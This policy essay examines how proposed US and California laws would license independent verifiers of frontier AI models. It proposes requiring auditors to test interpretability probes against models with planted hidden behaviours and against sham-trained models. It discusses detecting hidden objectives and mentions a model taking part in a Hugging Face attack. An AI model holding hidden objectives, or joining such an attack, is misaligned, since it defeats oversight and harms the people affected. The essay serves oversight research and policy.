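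Two other provisions could help interpretability teams. Developers would have to give an IVO timely access to the systems it reasonably needs, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on that access in its report. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist but would remain fully responsible for the work. A firm that only builds and runs probes would probably enter the market as a subcontractor, and the IVO would then need to know how accurate the firm's probes are.

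The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought Congress could combine several AI bills for a December vote. The package these bills came from would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. According to Trahan's office, it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A standard for audit tools that existed only in state rules might therefore not last long.

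California may follow the federal model before Congress does. Newsom's order also asked for recommendations, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts and published in November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the state would also license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that failed to maintain their independence or technical expertise.

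Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If a standard required a developer to show that its model had no hidden objective, a private organisation would decide which probe, cut-off and prompts were enough to show this. The governor's summary includes no check that such a procedure measures what the standard describes. The proposals are not binding, but legislators could introduce bills when they returned on 7 December.

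### Europe's code and the existing standards

The European Union has the clearest statement of what makes an evaluation good. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The chapter on safety and security commits developers to rigorous evaluations with three qualities:

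- internal validity, which means that the result reflects what the test set out to measure and not a flaw in the test;
- external validity, which means that the result holds outside the test;
- reproducibility, which means that someone else can get the same result from the same materials.

A probe lacks internal validity if it reacts to formal wording, and external validity if it works only on planted behaviours. The code requires signatories to always assess four risks, including loss of control, and its suggested methods include model organisms. It also generally calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

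But these are the developer's commitments. The code does not license evaluators or approve their tools, and it sets no minimum number of test models or maximum error rate. A developer could simply report that it had considered external validity, and the EU's AI Office would have to challenge such reports case by case.

Other standards deal mainly with organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how a company should manage its AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the competence of the bodies that certify companies against it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes METR, has a standard, AEF-1, on the independence, access and transparency that an evaluation needs. Researchers have proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. AEF-1 and the Assurance Levels describe the conditions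 and depth of an audit more than the accuracy of its tools.

NIST might fill the gap. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models and develops standards. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte wants to make the centre permanent and that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants it to concentrate on standards. NIST already makes reference materials for chemists, so it would be well suited to building a reference collection of planted and sham-trained models.

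The most useful existing standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which applies to testing laboratories of all kinds and does not mention AI. A laboratory that develops its own method must validate it, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and, where possible, compare its results with those of other laboratories. An accreditation body then accredits the laboratory for particular kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water needs separate accreditation for DNA tests. SB 813 tells the agency to consider international standards and to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable, so the agency could refer to ISO/IEC 17025 without new legislation. However, the standard lets the laboratory and its customers decide how much error is acceptable. Accreditation is common among forensic laboratories, and it did not prevent the weak validations of DNA software.

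### Certifying the auditor or the tool

| Instrument | Status | What it certifies | What it asks about methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Signed September 2026; IVO requirements due May 2027 | The auditor | A list of the methods |
| AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; compulsory from 2029 | Neither, since auditors only register | A written procedure that refers to standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | The auditor, with its methods as part of the plan | A finding that the whole plan is adequate |
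| California's November recommendations | Not binding | The auditor | Test procedures based on state standards |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | Neither | Validity and reproducibility |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | In general use, not specific to AI | The laboratory, for particular kinds of test | Validation of in-house methods |

No instrument in the table certifies a tool so that any competent user can rely on it, as FDA clearance does for a blood test. The American instruments resemble CLIA, which certifies the laboratory. AB 1405's registration resembles the CLIA certificate that lets a laboratory start work before its first inspection, and an IVO title or licence resembles the certificate issued after that inspection.

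The AI laws also require much less than CLIA. SB 813 does not require routine inspections or proficiency testing. More importantly, CLIA's rule for in-house tests, if applied to audit tools, would require more evidence than California does now. The FRONTIER Act might come close to CLIA on this point if the regulations defined "adequate" well.

Starting with the auditor is still reasonable, because an organisation can keep its licence for years and repeatedly show that its current tools work.

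### A clause for the IVO application

SB 813 lets the agency decide what information an application must contain, so it could probably add a requirement like the following by regulation:

> For each method the applicant uses to draw conclusions from a model's internal computations, the application shall state:
>
> (1) the property the method detects, the models and users it is meant for, and the decisions its result may support, including whether a negative result may support releasing a model;
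>
> (2) the scores from rebuilding the method at least 10 separate times on one model, with new prompts each time;
>
> (3) how many models the method flagged out of at least 30 with different planted behaviours, and how many out of at least 30 sham-trained models, with 95% confidence intervals and separate figures for each way of planting the behaviours. People other than the method's developers shall prepare these models and keep them secret until the test;
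>
> (4) the name and supplier of every other AI model the method relies on; and
>
> (5) which changes to the method or the target model will lead the applicant to repeat the tests in (2) and (3).
>
> An applicant that has not done one of these tests shall write "not tested" in the application and in every audit report that relies on the method.

The clause has no pass mark because the evidence does not yet support one. Even the best tool in AuditBench missed many planted behaviours, and nobody has measured its false alarms. A high pass mark would leave California without interpretability audits, and a low one would give state approval to tools that miss a great deal. A pass mark for tools might also go beyond the agency's powers, because its criteria apply to auditors. The agency could add one later for tools whose negative results support a release.

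The minimum numbers are meant to prevent the token compliance that the DNA standard allowed. A tool that classified all 60 models correctly would have a sensitivity and specificity of at least about 90%, each with 95% confidence. Ten rebuilds give only a rough estimate of the spread, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimated standard deviation, but most auditors could manage that many for a linear probe. Auditors who rely on large sparse autoencoders might have to write "not tested".

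The agency could still designate an applicant that wrote "not tested" on every line. But those words would appear in the applicant's audit reports, where a developer's lawyers, a plaintiff's lawyers and the press could see them. This might make the audit less useful to the developer in court, which would give developers a reason to choose auditors who had done the tests.

The requirement for planted models is the hardest to meet. An outside auditor can plant behaviours in an openly available model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, but not in a developer's private model without the developer's help. At first, most results would therefore come from open models and would show only that the procedure for building the tool works. A shared collection of planted models would save each applicant from preparing 60 of its own.

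SB 813 also requires the agency, where practicable, to accept reports that auditors prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq suggests that work under ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or SOC 2, an accounting standard for a company's controls, might qualify after a comparison of the requirements. Accepting these reports is sensible for staffing and conflicts of interest, but the agency should make clear that they cannot replace the tests in (2) and (3), because none of those frameworks measures the accuracy of a probe.

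### Should verifiers compete?

The case for licensing private verifiers comes largely from Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Fathom (2026) argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so written rules would soon be out of date. It proposes that the government set one public standard for the outcome and license several competing organisations to verify it. These organisations would improve their methods over time, and the government would revoke the licence of any whose work "does not hold up in the field". Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts behind California's November recommendations, had earlier proposed a similar scheme, called "regulatory markets", with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

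Keller Scholl objects that such verifiers could end up like credit rating agencies. Companies that sell bonds pay these agencies to rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. A seller could ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most generous one.

Research on ratings suggests that competition can make this worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch gained ground on the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. The evidence comes from corporate bonds, where the agencies had long records and investors could eventually see which companies had defaulted. Hidden objectives in AI models may never be discovered, so a lenient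 verifier would face even less risk of being found out.

The FRONTIER Act guards against part of this problem. A very large developer could not avoid an assessment, and it could not suppress an unfavourable report, because the Commerce Department would receive the report at the same time as the developer. But the developer would still choose its verifier and could presumably choose another next time. Only a few companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing a single client could ruin one.

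Fathom's argument depends on the government being able to tell an accurate verifier from an inaccurate one. Competition should then reward better tools; otherwise, verifiers will probably compete on price, speed and how little trouble they cause. Public results from proficiency tests on models with planted behaviours would let the government and the public compare verifiers long before any catastrophe, and Fathom wants the government to have more ways to intervene early. Evidence about tools is therefore worth collecting on either view, though Scholl's objection is a reason not to let verifiers and their clients control it.

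### Who pays and who chooses

Under SB 813, an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for its annual compliance audits. These rules bar companies from paying for a favorable result, but they don't remove other pressures on auditors. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

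Payment can also take the form of free model credits. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A better-funded investigator might have bought its own credits, but it would still have needed a capable model, which few companies make.

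SB 813 requires an IVO to have no "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. An auditor whose tools run only on the target developer's models arguably has such a dependence. The developer could change the model without notice, withdraw access, or unknowingly supply an auditing model that shares the target model's flaws. The fourth item in the draft clause would at least require disclosure of the problem. A stricter rule would make the auditor repeat a sample of its work with a model from another supplier.

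The November recommendations ask California to consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. The best evidence for this idea comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), in which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, and 473 industrial plants. Ordinarily, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and the auditors reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

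The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors contributed by itself. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they were possible because someone could return to a chimney with a reliable instrument. A second audit of an AI model would use tools whose accuracy is also in doubt. Mixing models with planted behaviours into the assigned work would partly substitute for repeat measurements, and a state could do this more easily if it assigned the work than if it left developers to hire auditors.

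In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each complex security. The final law ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never put it into practice. AI developers could also object that an assigned auditor needs access to their most valuable secrets.

Assignment would also need funding. The November recommendations include a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, which is unhelpful while they remain voluntary. But California could use some of CalCompute's computing power to build and store a shared collection of test models.

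Finally, before officials assign auditors, they need to know which models each auditor's tools have been tested on, and with what results. Otherwise, a random draw could send a firm to a developer whose models its probes do not fit. An SB 813 application does not currently have to include either the models tested or the results.
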